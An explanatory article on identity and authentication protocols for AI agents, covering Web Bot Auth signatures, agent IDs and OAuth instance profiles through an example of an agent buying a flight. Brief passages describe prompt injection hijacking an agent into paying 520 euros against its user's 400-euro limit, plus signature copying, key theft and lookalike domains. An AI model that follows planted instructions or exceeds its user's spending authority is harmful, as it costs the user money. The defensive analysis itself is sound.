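# Industry-built identity and authentication protocols for AI agents

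## What AI agents do online and what others can see of them

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions such as browsing, calling online services or paying. Identity and authentication protocols for agents are shared technical rules that let an agent prove to a website, bank or other institution who runs it, whom it acts for and what that person allowed it to do. Authentication means checking that a party is who it claims to be, and authorization means deciding what an authenticated party may do. Web infrastructure firms, AI developers, card networks and academics have proposed such protocols because agents now shop, log in and pay on sites that cannot reliably recognise them.

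Meta had launched a consumer agent called Muse by early September 2026, and OpenAI has one called dots. Their makers promise that agents will book restaurant tables, clean out inboxes and buy shoes, according to a report in The Verge quoted in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026). Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* adds errands such as renewing a subscription or pulling a report.

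The amount of agent traffic online is uncertain. Angelo (2026), in *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season*, reported that Cheq, a security company that verifies shopping agents, recorded a hundredfold rise in agent traffic over 45 days after products such as Muse came out, though agents remained a small fraction of traffic. Cloudflare, whose network filters traffic for many websites, told reporters in Japan in August 2026 that agent traffic had grown by about 1,700% in a year and that bots of every kind made about six in ten requests for web pages, according to DeveloperZine's *AIエージェント向けのWebと実行環境は、人間向けと何が違うのか*. Both companies sell tools for managing agents, and agent traffic could have risen steeply from a low base and still be a modest share today. Cloudflare has since predicted that agent traffic may soon overtake human browsing, but it gave neither a current share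 nor a date, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*.

Sites disagree about whether to let agents in. Amazon told Meta that Muse's continued access broke its policies. JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab keep agents out of customers' accounts for security reasons, and Yelp admits only agents that pay for its data licence. But Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy have agreements with Meta that let Muse shop on their sites. United Airlines bars unauthorised third-party agents from booking flights, checking passengers in or changing accounts. United objects that agents need customers' personal information, including payment credentials, to make bookings, according to the CBS News report quoted in Slashdot's *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers* (2026). *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing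 the web* (Parvez, 2026) explains that some refusals are mistakes, in which a site's filter takes a customer's agent for a scraper, a program that copies content in bulk.

### One purchase and the parties to it

Suppose Ana tells an agent to buy a return flight for at most 400 euros. The agent works for her, whereas a crawler such as OpenAI's GPTBot fetches pages for the company that runs it. Lee's *The age of agents* uses almost the same task, booking a round trip to New York at the best price, to show how agents differ from older bots.

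Ana is the user, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The company that runs the agent is the operator, as Meta is for Muse. The airline is the site, a term that covers any website, merchant or service that receives an agent's request. Other firms usually stand between the operator and the site. The operator may rent the agent's browser from a remote-browser company such as Browserbase, and the airline may pay a company such as Cloudflare to filter requests before they reach its servers. Cloudflare also rents remote browsers to operators. When the agent pays, a card network such as Visa or Mastercard carries the payment request to Ana's bank.

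These parties know different things about the purchase. Ana knows what she asked for, and the operator has her instruction and whatever log it keeps of the agent's steps. The remote-browser company knows which customer rented the browser. The airline receives a series of requests from a data centre and, at checkout, a passenger name and a card number that a person or a program typed in. The bank receives the card number, the amount and the name of the merchant. Neither the airline nor the bank receives Ana's limit of 400 euros unless a protocol transmits it.

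Companies have long routed their employees' traffic through proxies, and individuals hide behind VPNs, which send many people's traffic through one address. A site that objected to these intermediaries could block the traffic and ask the visitor to switch the service off. According to Rijo, Cloudflare argues that a site loses this option once most of its visitors come through agents, and must then decide whether to trust the intermediary without direct information about the user. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes the server as receiving a request from an intermediary, with the user out of view.

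All this assumes that the agent runs on somebody else's computer. Some agents, such as OpenClaw, run on the user's machine, and others work inside a browser where the user is already logged in. The airline then receives requests from Ana's usual address, in her usual session, and may not be able to tell the agent from Ana. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers of public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) treats this as a separate problem and argues that when software does not declare itself, the service has to limit the action, for example with a spending cap or a fresh request for confirmation. Protocols that identify agents help little in this case unless the agent's maker chooses to use them.

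### Why the old signs of identity fail

Web clients do not have to authenticate themselves. A server has to use partial clues to guess who sent a request, as Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) explains, and servers have relied mostly on three kinds of clue.

The user-agent string is a line of text in which a client describes itself, for instance as a recent version of Chrome on Windows. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) points out that any program can send the same string as a browser or a well-known crawler. The server cannot tell the copy from the original.

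A network address (IP address) is harder to fake, since the server's reply has to arrive there. Many sites therefore keep lists of the addresses they expect a given company's traffic to come from. But operators tend to rent machines from cloud providers, which share addresses among their tenants and reassign them over time, and Rijo reckons that such a list is out of date the week after someone writes it. Sites also have to guess how many people share an address. Cloudflare gives the example of a site that allows each client ten requests a second. If the site infers that an address belongs to a VPN, it might allow that address a hundred, in effect estimating that ten people are behind it. And if Ana's agent shares an address with an abusive one, blocking the address stops both. Even so, Google signs only some of its own agent's requests, and in May 2026 it advised sites to keep address checks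 as the default, with signatures as a supplement.

Websites use the remaining clues to judge whether a visitor is human. The best known is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle that people are supposed to find easier than programs do. Gradient's *why web authentication breaks for ai agents*, a post by an investor in companies that build browser agents, says that much of web security also assumes a human user. Session timeouts are designed for people who walk away from their desks, rate limits are based on how fast people click, and behavioural scoring compares mouse movements and typing with human norms. "Impossible travel" checks flag an account that logs in from two distant places within too short a time. An agent working from data centres on two continents can trigger this check while doing what its user asked.

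Cloudflare observes that sites want some bots and do not want some humans, so better human detection would not solve the airline's problem. A perfect detector would correctly classify Ana's agent as a machine, but the airline still would not know whether the agent was acting for a customer or for a thief with a stolen card.

### Keys, signatures and access tokens

Most of the newer proposals rely on public-key cryptography. The operator's computer generates a private key, which the operator keeps secret, and a linked public key, which the operator publishes. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

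Software signs a message by combining it with the private key to produce a short value called a digital signature. Anyone with the public key can then check the signature against the message. The check succeeds only if the matching private key produced that signature for exactly that message. If someone alters a signed order from 400 euros to 500, the check fails. Unlike a user-agent string, which anyone can copy, a signature cannot be forged without the private key.

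The check shows only that someone holding the private key signed the message. It is evidence about a company only if something ties the key to that company. In the signing scheme Rijo describes, the operator makes that link by publishing its public key at a fixed location on a web domain it controls. If a site fetches the key from OpenAI's domain and the signature matches, the site can conclude that OpenAI, or someone who stole its key, sent the request, but it cannot tell from this whether Ana wanted the flight.

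Access tokens let Ana give an agent access to her airline account without sharing her password. If she gave the agent her password, the airline would mistake the agent for Ana, and the agent could do anything in the account that she can. Instead, she logs in on the airline's own page and approves the agent's access, and the airline issues a token, a string of characters that the agent presents in place of the password. The airline can limit what the token allows, for example by letting the agent book flights but not change the account's email address, and can set an expiry time. Ana can cancel the token without changing her password.

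Anyone who holds an ordinary token can use it, so a thief who copies one can use it until it expires or Ana cancels it. Designers can reduce this risk by binding the token to a key, which means the holder must also produce a fresh signature with each use.

### Five questions about one ticket

An airline, a bank or a court might ask five questions about Ana's purchase: whose software made it, which agent it was, who sent the agent, what the agent had permission to do, and who is responsible if something goes wrong. Answering one question can leave the others unanswered, and each has its own candidate protocols.

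If an airline can verify who operates the software visiting its site, it can admit OpenAI's agent and turn away a scraper that has copied the agent's user-agent string. The main candidate for verifying operators is Web Bot Auth, a scheme for signing web requests that is now at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. But Lee describes agents whose requests carry the signature of the remote-browser platform they use, so an airline may learn that a request came from Browserbase without learning which company built the agent driving the browser.

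One operator runs many copies of its agent at the same time, so an airline might also ask which agent it is dealing with. If one copy holds seats all night and never pays, an airline that knows only the operator must either tolerate this or block the operator's other customers too, including Ana. An agent ID, which identifies an agent or one running copy of it, would let the airline act against only that agent or copy. *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026) describes one proposed design, DNSid, which would tie each agent's lasting identity to an existing domain name. The proposal comes from Innovation Labs, a division of a company that runs domain-name registries.

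Identifying who sent the agent means identifying Ana. Her name in the passenger field proves only that something entered it there, and a bank that suspects a stolen card will want better evidence. An access token issued for her account would provide some, and so might Cloudflare's Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. But Ana might prefer to compare fares without telling every airline who she is.

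Suppose the agent pays 520 euros. The operator is genuine, the customer is real and the card is valid, but Ana never agreed to the price. Her instruction determines what the agent had permission to do, and the airline and the bank need a record of that instruction that they can check. Loosemore describes a permission that states what the agent may do, how much it may spend and until when. Before acting, the service checks that the permission covers this exact action and has not expired or been cancelled. Delegation tokens are meant to let a user give an agent this kind of limited authority. Payment mandates, which are signed records of what a user allowed an agent to buy, apply the idea to purchases.

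The hardest of the five questions is who answers for the extra 120 euros, and a signature alone can't settle it. The agent may have misread the fare. A page it visited may have contained planted text that made it follow someone else's instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. The airline may have raised the price between search and checkout, or Ana may have raised her limit and later denied it. Signed receipts and mandates can help a court decide which of these happened, but contracts, card-network rules and the law determine who bears the loss. *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* (Komaitis and Chowdhury, 2026) compares AI agents with brokers and estate agents, who also act on incomplete information and sometimes against their clients' interests. The comparison doesn't extend to blame, because a broker, unlike an AI agent, can be a defendant. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit,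 a US federal appeals court, ruled that under the federal hacking law a person does the "accessing", not the agentic tool. As Techdirt remarked, it is still difficult to work out which person that is.

Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that the web's new identity layer will let a site know who has arrived without helping it decide whether to let them in. Every protocol in this field can therefore be tested by what an institution can learn from it and what the institution can do with that knowledge. An airline that verifies OpenAI's signature learns that the request came from OpenAI's platform. It can then admit the traffic, slow it down, refuse it or complain to OpenAI. It cannot find Ana, read her spending limit or establish who owes whom 120 euros from the signature alone.

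## Authentication of the operator by signed web requests

Web Bot Auth is a scheme in which operators sign their agents' requests. It uses HTTP Message Signatures, a general method for signing web requests that the IETF published in February 2024 as RFC 9421. RFC 9421 leaves much open, including which parts of a request to sign and where a site should look for the key. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google settle those choices for bots and agents. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months unless updated.

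### One signed request

Suppose Ana's agent asks the airline for fares from Berlin to Lisbon. A web request starts with a line stating what the client wants, followed by headers, which are lines of information about the request. Under the September 2026 draft, and with invented names and shortened values, the agent's request could look like this:

```
GET /fares?from=BER&to=LIS HTTP/1.1
Host: airline.example
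Signature-Agent: sig="https://operator.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
    created=1796428800;expires=1796428860;
    keyid="poqkLG...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:RdNFx5...:
```

The first line requests a page of fares, and the Host line gives the airline's site. An unsigned request would also have both. The other three headers belong to Web Bot Auth. A request can carry more than one signature, so the label "sig" links these three headers.

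Signature-Agent holds the address at which the operator publishes its keys. Signature-Input lists what the operator signed and the signature's parameters. The items in parentheses are the covered components, the parts of the request that the signature protects. Here "@authority" stands for the airline's domain name, and the second item stands for the operator's address in the line above. The values "created" and "expires" count seconds from the start of 1970 and are a minute apart in this request. The "keyid" is a fingerprint computed from the public key, so the operator cannot choose it freely. The "tag" is always "web-bot-auth", which lets a site ignore signatures made for other purposes. The last header, Signature, contains the signature itself.

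To make the signature, the operator's software writes a text with one line for each covered component and its value, adds a final line with the parameters, and signs the text with the private key. The airline rebuilds this text from the request it receives and checks the signature against it. If anyone has changed the domain, the operator's address, the times or the fingerprint, the two texts differ and the check fails.

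Anything outside the covered components can change without invalidating the signature. The route in Ana's request is not covered, so an intermediary could change Lisbon to London. An operator can prevent this by also covering the page's full address or individual search terms. Meunier and Major advise this for operators who want a narrower signature, but a request that covers only the domain and the operator's address still conforms to the draft.

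### Finding the key and checking the signature

The airline finds the operator's public key by taking the address in Signature-Agent and adding a fixed path, `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`. The file there, called the key directory, lists the operator's current public keys, sometimes with start and end dates. Meunier and Major also allow an operator to point to a key file elsewhere on a domain, but many sites let their users publish files, so a key file at another address might belong to one of those users. The fixed path is reserved for whoever runs the domain.

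The airline can do the check itself or leave it to the company that filters its traffic, which Rijo says is more common.

1. The verifier reads the three headers. If it cannot make sense of them, it may reject the request as malformed.
2. It looks in its own store for a key that matches both the operator's address and the fingerprint. If it has none, it can fetch the directory over an encrypted connection, without following redirects to other addresses.
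3. It rebuilds the signed text, checks the signature with the key, and confirms that the signature has not expired.

A verifier classifies each request as verified, invalid or unverified. "Unverified" means the verifier lacked the information to decide, for example because the directory did not load. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat such a request as they would have before the scheme existed. They give the same advice for unsigned requests, which make up most web traffic, because a missing signature is not evidence that the sender is automated or evading anything.

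An operator needs to replace its keys from time to time. It adds the new key to its directory, leaves the old one there until it expires, and then removes it. The airline doesn't have to change its rules or logs because they refer to the directory's address, which stays the same. If the airline identified operators by their keys instead, an operator would appear to be a new one after every replacement.

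The verifier must store each key together with the address it came from. Suppose a scraper's owner publishes a key on his own domain, and the airline stores it under its fingerprint alone. The scraper then signs a request with that key but puts OpenAI's address in Signature-Agent. The airline finds the key by its fingerprint, verifies the signature and logs a visit from OpenAI. OpenAI cannot detect or stop this, because the airline never fetches OpenAI's directory. If the airline instead looks up the key and OpenAI's address together, it finds no match in its store, fetches OpenAI's directory and doesn't find the key there either.

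Jonathan Hoyland raised a related problem at an IETF meeting in November 2025: anyone can copy someone else's public key and host it at their own address (IETF, 2025). The copyist cannot sign anything with it but might pass himself off as the owner of another company's agent. To prevent this, Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth*, a set of instructions for operators, requires the operator's server to sign the directory with every key in it, and the signature must cover the server's domain name. A copyist cannot do that without the private keys. Meunier and Major recommend this proof but make it optional when the verifier fetches the directory itself.

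### Copied signatures, stolen keys and unsigned bodies

A signature that covers only the airline's domain is valid for any request to that airline until the signature expires. Someone who copies it from Ana's fare search could attach it to a booking request, but not to a request to a different airline. Encryption hides the request from strangers on the network, so the signature is easiest to copy for people who handle the request in readable form, such as staff at the remote-browser company or anyone who obtains a filtering company's logs.

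Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Cloudflare tells operators that a minute is often enough. Rijo connects this stricter advice to the fact that Cloudflare doesn't check whether it has seen a signature before. But the sample signature in Cloudflare's instructions lasts an hour.

A site can stop the reuse of copied requests altogether by requiring a nonce, a random value that the operator uses once, and refusing any request whose nonce it has already seen. In the March 2026 version of *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture*, Meunier and Major (2026) advised every agent to send a nonce. The later September draft omits this advice and refers readers to RFC 9421. Nonces are awkward for a large site because all of its servers have to share one up-to-date record of the values they have seen. A site that wants more protection can still respond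 to a request by asking the agent for a fresh signature.

Stolen keys are harder to deal with than copied signatures because the draft provides no way to revoke a key. An operator whose private key leaks can only remove the public key from its directory. It has no way to alert verifiers, and each one goes on accepting the key until it next refreshes its stored copy. In the draft's sample directory, that copy is valid for a day. Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only measure that acts faster, but short lifetimes help only against copied signatures, since a thief with the private key can keep making new ones.

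When Ana's agent books the flight, the passenger's name, the fare and the card number travel in the body of the request, the part that holds submitted data. None of the components an operator can choose to sign covers the body directly. To protect the booking, the operator has to compute a hash of the body (a short value that changes if the data change), put it in a header called Content-Digest, and sign that header. Without this step, the signature does not reveal a change in the fare from 400 euros to 500. Meunier and Major leave the step optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages, and because an agent would have to hold each body in memory to hash it before sending. Their reasoning suits a crawler better than a shopping agent, whose most important requests are the few that submit data.

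### From Cloudflare's proposal to an IETF draft

Cloudflare published the proposal on 15 May 2025, and Meunier filed the first Internet-Draft the same month. By 1 July Cloudflare was accepting signatures in its verified bots programme, a list of bots it has vetted. Rijo reports that on 1 July it also opened a private trial of a service that charges crawlers for access. Such a service would be hard to run without knowing who operates each crawler. Cloudflare introduced the signed agents category on 28 August 2025.

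The IETF moved more slowly. *webbotauth* (2025), a summary of a first exploratory meeting on 21 July, records presentations from Cloudflare, Google, OpenAI and the BBC, and disagreement about whether the work should cover AI agents at all. The IETF approved a working group's charter on 23 October. The charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* page, covers agents that fetch or interact with content for end users, but excludes authenticating those users, tracking bots' reputations and defining a vocabulary for bots' intentions.

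Several engineers objected to the drafts when the new group met in Montréal on 4 November 2025. According to the IETF minutes, Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell wanted the group to define the problem and its use cases first, and the chairs dropped the detailed presentations. Campbell also suggested a simpler method, mutual TLS, in which the client presents a certificate while setting up the encrypted connection. Meunier and Major argue for signing the request itself because the signature then travels with it through intermediaries. If an airline is behind Cloudflare, the agent's encrypted connection ends at Cloudflare, so a certificate presented there would not reach the airline.

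In April, *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) set out what sites and bot operators might each want from the work, to help the group agree on its scope. The scope was still unsettled in July, when the chairs scheduled forty minutes each for the signature draft and Rescorla's rival proposal for anonymous authentication (IETF, 2026).

The group adopted Meunier and Major's draft on 1 September 2026 as the starting point for a standard, and the text can still change substantially. The charter had called for sending two finished specifications to the IETF's leadership for review by April 2026, and a guide to operations by August. The group had adopted no documents before September, so it missed both deadlines.

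The March version of the draft only recommended the Signature-Agent header, but the September version requires it. Without the header, a signature identifies only a key, and if two domains publish that key, a site cannot tell which one to attribute the request to. The September introduction also says that sites can validate a service's "identifier" rather than its "identity", which is a more modest and more accurate claim.

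The September text of the signature draft appears to be the latest version. The IETF met again in San Francisco in November 2026, but the meeting does not seem to have produced a new one. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes the identification of agents as a recurring theme there, citing sessions on OAuth (the system behind most access tokens), on identities for software running across several cloud systems, and on tracing what agents do under delegation.

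Companies have adopted the protocol while its text is still changing. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, Visa and Mastercard have built agent payment schemes on the protocol, and Meta began signing a small share of Muse's requests around 12 October, according to *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026). The format of Signature-Agent has changed twice. In Cloudflare's first sample request it held a bare domain name, and later it became a full address in quotation marks. The September draft requires a label before the address, as in Ana's request above. Cloudflare's instructions still follow the second version and warn operators that requests with the label will fail. So if the airline relies on Cloudflare to check signatures, and Cloudflare's system works as its instructions describe, a request that follows the newest draft will fail.

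### How a signature earns the label "signed agent"

Cloudflare requires more than a valid signature to include an agent in its signed agents category. According to Lee, end users must generally direct the agent, the agent's infrastructure or remote-browser platform must sign its requests with Web Bot Auth, and the agent must comply with Cloudflare's policy for signed agents.

To apply for Cloudflare's signed agents list or verified bots list, an operator publishes its key directory and submits the directory's address through a form in Cloudflare's dashboard. Cloudflare accepts the operator's signatures only after checking the submission. If a submitted key is already in Cloudflare's records, the company works with the operator to replace it. Agent Community's critical post *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* adds that applicants must reach a certain volume of traffic, and that Cloudflare removes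 agents from the list when their traffic drops off and restores them when it returns. The post describes this as both quality control and gatekeeping.

Registration goes against one of Meunier and Major's aims for the protocol, which was to let an operator and a site use it with no earlier relationship. In Cloudflare's programme, the airline and the operator still need no relationship with each other, but the operator needs one with Cloudflare.

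The first agents on the list were ChatGPT agent, Goose (an open-source agent from the payments company Block), and the remote-browser platforms Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Lee explains the difference between the two lists with two Cloudflare products. The company's URL Scanner, which uses its remote-browser service to visit and inspect web addresses, is a verified bot because one known team directs it and it has its own signature. The browser service itself is a signed agent because customers decide what it does. Cloudflare can therefore assess what a verified bot is for, but a signed agent's purpose depends on who is using it at the time.

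Cloudflare's customers can allow or challenge signed traffic in their security rules, so being on the list does not guarantee an agent access to any particular site. Cloudflare also publishes a page for each listed agent showing its traffic. However, an airline that writes one rule for all listed agents will treat ChatGPT agent the same as every program running on a rented Browserbase browser.

The draft partly solves the problem of rented browsers. The company that built Ana's agent can sign the request first, and the remote-browser company can then add a second signature that covers the first. The airline can check both and learn that the browser company forwarded a request carrying the agent company's signature. But Meunier and Major warn that this doesn't prove the agent company authorised the browser company to act for it. Cloudflare's instructions also exclude the labelled components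 that this arrangement needs.

### What a valid signature proves

According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves only that someone who holds a private key signed the covered parts of the request, and that the operator's address publishes the matching public key. They add that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request.

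The airline can still recognise an operator it has dealt with before, even if the operator has moved to new machines with new network addresses. It does not need to know which company is behind the address.

Meunier and Major think that the address is enough for lists of permitted and forbidden bots, while Nottingham writes that such lists imply some link to a real-world identity. Each seems right about a different kind of list. An airline can admit an address because the agents behind it have behaved well for six months, without knowing anything else about it. But to admit OpenAI's agent on its first visit because it trusts OpenAI, the airline has to know that the address belongs to OpenAI.

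To judge whether the agent is trustworthy, the airline would need information about the domain's owner and the person instructing the agent, which a valid signature does not provide.

### A signed agent with a malicious user

Suppose Max has an account with the same operator as Ana and tells his agent to use a stolen card to book a flight he can resell. His agent's request carries the operator's address and a signature from the operator's key, as Ana's does. It would pass the same checks, and Cloudflare would place it in the same category as hers.

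When Browserbase joined the programme, it announced that Web Bot Auth would let it "assert the good intentions" of its customers' agents in a cryptographically secure way. The airline can use the cryptographic signature to confirm that Browserbase, or someone with its key, made that assertion. The signature cannot establish whether Max has good intentions, and Browserbase's word on that is only as reliable as its knowledge of its customers.

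The signature can still be weak evidence about Max. If an operator checks its customers' payment details and closes accounts after complaints, its traffic may contain less fraud than unsigned traffic. The airline can test this by grouping disputed payments by the address that signed each booking. After a few months, it might find that one operator's bookings are disputed twice as often as another's. That would help it decide how many extra checks to apply to each operator's customers, but Ana and Max would still get the same score.

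If the airline discovers the fraud and blocks the operator, it shuts out Ana too. Some operators may offer finer distinctions. Amazon signs browser traffic from Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which companies run agents, with one key for the whole service, and plans separate keys for its customers. Keys for individual people would be more precise still, but Meunier and Major advise against them because sites could use them to track users. Their March version forbade such keys. To act against Max's account alone, the airline therefore needs something in addition to the signature, such as the Hashed User ID that Rijo describes.

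Otherwise the airline has to complain to the operator, which can look up who was using the agent. Most signatures cover little of the request. If the signature covers only the airline's domain, the operator can reply that somebody copied it from a harmless search and attached it to the booking. A signature over the method, the page and the contents of the booking would make that reply much harder to believe. The airline could ask for such a signature before it accepts a payment.

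### A new domain with a valid key

Max could avoid established operators by registering a domain that resembles the name of a well-known AI company. He could then generate a key pair with free software, publish the public key at the fixed path, and have his agent sign every request with the private key. A site that follows the draft would correctly find each signature valid, because the request does come from someone who holds the private key matching the public key on that domain.

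The airline learns only that it has not seen this domain before. If it blocks the domain after a fraudulent booking, Max can register another the same afternoon. Meunier and Major acknowledge that nothing prevents this and that their protocol is for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. Blocking domains will therefore do little against someone like Max. Accepting only domains on an approved list works better, because he cannot sign as a domain whose keys he does not control, and any new domain he registers would not be on the list.

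Whether Max's first request succeeds thus depends more on the verifier's policy than on the cryptography. Stytch, a company that sells login and fraud-prevention tools, requires no registration from agents that send the Web Bot Auth headers, according to Solot-Kehl's *Web Bot Auth*. An airline using such a service would have to decide for itself whether to trust an unfamiliar domain. Cloudflare would not recognize the signature until Max had applied and been accepted, so an airline that admits only listed agents would turn him away.

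An honest start-up with a week-old domain would be treated the same as Max in both cases. It can build a good record with one airline by behaving well, but the draft contains no way for that airline to share its opinion with another. The start-up has to begin again at each site or persuade a company such as Cloudflare to add it to a list that many sites already use.

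## What an agent ID should name

The airline needs a more specific name than the operator's to act against one agent that holds seats overnight without paying. An agent ID could provide one, but the ID might refer to any of five things.

| What the ID names | In Ana's purchase | What else has the same ID |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The AI model that chooses the agent's steps | Every agent built on that model, at any company |
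| Product | The operator's shopping agent | The agents of all the operator's customers |
| Running copy | One program on one server | Any other task that program handles |
| Session | The conversation in which Ana asked for the flight | Nothing |
| User's account | Ana's account with the operator | Ana's other sessions |

The best choice depends on what went wrong. If a bug in the product caused the holds, the airline wants the operator to fix every copy. If planted text hijacked one session, blocking the whole product would shut out customers who did nothing wrong. If Max is holding the seats to resell them, closing his session achieves little, because he can open another in seconds.

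### An identifier and its attributes

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for the session and develops an idea sketched earlier in *Visibility into AI Agents*. It defines an "instance" of an AI system by its context window, which is the text the model is working from, and by the user who started the instance. Ana's conversation about the flight is one instance. If she asks the system to regenerate an answer, she creates a second instance, because the two versions of the conversation can now develop separately.

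The proposed ID has two parts, an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a unique string with the suggested form `system_identifier:instance_identifier`. The first half is the same for every session on a system (a model together with the software around it), and the second half belongs to one session only. Attributes are any further information that could help someone dealing with the agent, such as a record of past incidents, the operator's standing instructions to the model, or a system card, which is a developer's published description of a system and its test results. Attributes can be narrow or broad. For example, an incident record could cover Ana's session, everything her agents have ever done, or every agent running the same version of the system.

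For a first trial, Chan and colleagues suggest only three attributes: a system card, a database of incidents involving the system, and links to the sessions that the current session came from or created. They would attach the user's identity only when the stakes are high, such as when a company's agent controls critical infrastructure, and might let only public authorities see it.

The operator would issue the ID, since it can see when a session starts. A saved conversation that a user reopens would keep its old ID, because earlier incidents may still explain how the agent behaves. A conversation that branches from another would get a new ID with a link to the original. If the operator builds its agent on another company's AI service, it should pass on that company's ID or link to it.

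An attacker could alter an ID on its way to the airline, forge one in the operator's name, or attach Ana's genuine ID to his own agent. Encrypted connections protect against the first attack and the operator's digital signature against the second. To prevent the third, the operator has to bind the ID to the agent's own messages. Chan and colleagues cite C2PA, a standard for signed statements about where content came from, as one way to do this. These protections don't ensure that the ID's attributes are accurate. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card, so a correctly signed ID could have pointed to an outdated description.

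A later paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), added an agent's tools and memory to the definition of an instance. It compared agent IDs with the process numbers an operating system uses to monitor running programs and limit their resources. It also separated the ID from "identity binding", which means authenticating a person or company and linking them to an agent. The link need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold Ana's name and release it in a legal dispute, much as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

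### Incident response and certification

The case for a session ID is clearest when one agent causes trouble in several places. In a scenario from *IDs for AI Systems*, a recommendation agent malfunctions without its user noticing, spams discussion forums and sends malformed requests to other services. Each service has the agent's ID and reports it to the operator. Because the reports share an ID, the operator can trace them to one session, investigate it and shut it down. A forum could instead cancel the agent's access token, but the agent could still disrupt other services, which would not recognise it from a token that only the forum accepts.

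The same would apply if Ana's agent held a few seats at each of ten airlines. No single airline would see anything unusual. The common ID that lets the operator find the fault could also let the airlines compare their records on Ana, which is a drawback of the design.

In another scenario, a user has an agent make scam calls. The agent creates subagents at several AI companies, and the telephone company records each subagent's ID along with the call. Police then follow the links from the subagents to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues claim only a modest benefit, since police could also trace the network addresses through internet providers. IDs may save time rather than make a new kind of investigation possible. The scammer could also choose companies that issue no IDs, unless the telephone company refuses to connect agents without them.

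IDs could also carry certificates. Before Ana's agent shares her passport number with a hotel's agent, she might want assurance that nobody has planted instructions in the hotel's agent. An auditor could inspect that agent's history, confirm that it contains no prompt injection and add a certificate to its ID. Doing so would require showing the auditor the whole history, including other guests' details. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* lists other things a certificate might cover, such as which tools an agent can use and how much it may do without human review.

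Experience with website certificates gives reason for caution about certifying agents. TrustArc, formerly TRUSTe, certified websites' privacy practices but often did none of the checks it claimed to do. A 2009 study by Edelman, which the 2025 paper cites, found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, presumably because sites with something to hide had more use for a certificate. Agent certificates could attract similar customers if the certifier's income depends on selling certificates.

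Chan and colleagues concede several other limits. An operator can't detect every new instance, because a user can combine the outputs of two sessions in their own program. Users can lend IDs to each other. If people trust a weak ID system too much, they may accuse an innocent user whose ID somebody copied, so investigators should not treat an ID as conclusive. Attackers could use IDs to pick valuable targets. A site that serves both agents and ordinary software could not easily require an ID from every automated visitor, because ordinary software has none. The 2024 paper therefore recommends limited experiments, mainly where agents move large sums or contact people. Sites could slow down agents without IDs but should still admit them.

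### Identifiers and partial identifiers

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) defines more formally when an ID singles out an agent. Its definitions apply within a domain, such as one trading platform. Here, *v*(*a*, *x*) denotes the value of attribute *a* for agent *x*. A value may be missing because the attribute does not apply to the agent or because the agent withholds it.

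An attribute *i* is the domain's **identifier** if it meets two conditions:

- *v*(*i*, *x*) exists for every agent *x* in the domain.
- *v*(*i*, *x*₁) ≠ *v*(*i*, *x*₂) whenever *x*₁ and *x*₂ are distinct agents.

Any other attribute *a* is a **partial identifier** if two or more agents share a value for it, that is, if |{*x* : *v*(*a*, *x*) = *k*}| > 1 for some value *k*.

In their example, two agents, AgentX and AgentY, run the same release of a model. A hash of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, is 0x9af4 for both. The hash narrows the search to agents on that release but cannot distinguish between the two, so it is a partial identifier. Under a strict reading of the definition, it became one only when AgentY started, because until then AgentX was the only agent on the release.

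Ramil and colleagues choose a decentralised identifier (DID) as the full identifier. An agent's owner generates the DID from a public key without a central registrar, and the agent proves the DID is its own by signing a challenge with the matching private key.

The second condition refers to "distinct agents", so it can be applied only after someone has decided what counts as one agent. The airline can't use it to determine whether Ana's reopened conversation is a new agent or the old one. It also allows one person to own a thousand agents, provided each has its own identifier.

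### Software and instances at the IETF

Engineers working on OAuth, the system behind most access tokens, face the same question about what counts as one agent. An AI company that uses OAuth registers a single client identifier and runs many agents under it. McGuinness (2026) explains in *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* that a service receiving their tokens sees only the company's identifier. This mattered less when clients were long-lived servers that people configured by hand, but agents start and stop continuously. In *Client instances are actors not new clients*, McGuinness points out that an investigator cannot tell from a token naming only "planner-agent" which copy acted, with what key or on whose authority.

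McGuinness proposes adding an instance ID to the token. An "attester", usually the AI company's own control software, vouches for each agent and gives it an ID that it keeps for as long as it exists. The proposal forbids deriving this ID from the agent's key, because an agent may change its key when it moves to another server, and services should still recognise it afterwards.

An airline that receives such an ID depends on the attester's records. If the attester belongs to the operator, the ID is only as reliable as the operator's own records. Evidence from secure hardware or an independent attester would be stronger, and McGuinness forbids operators to present their own claims as either kind of evidence.

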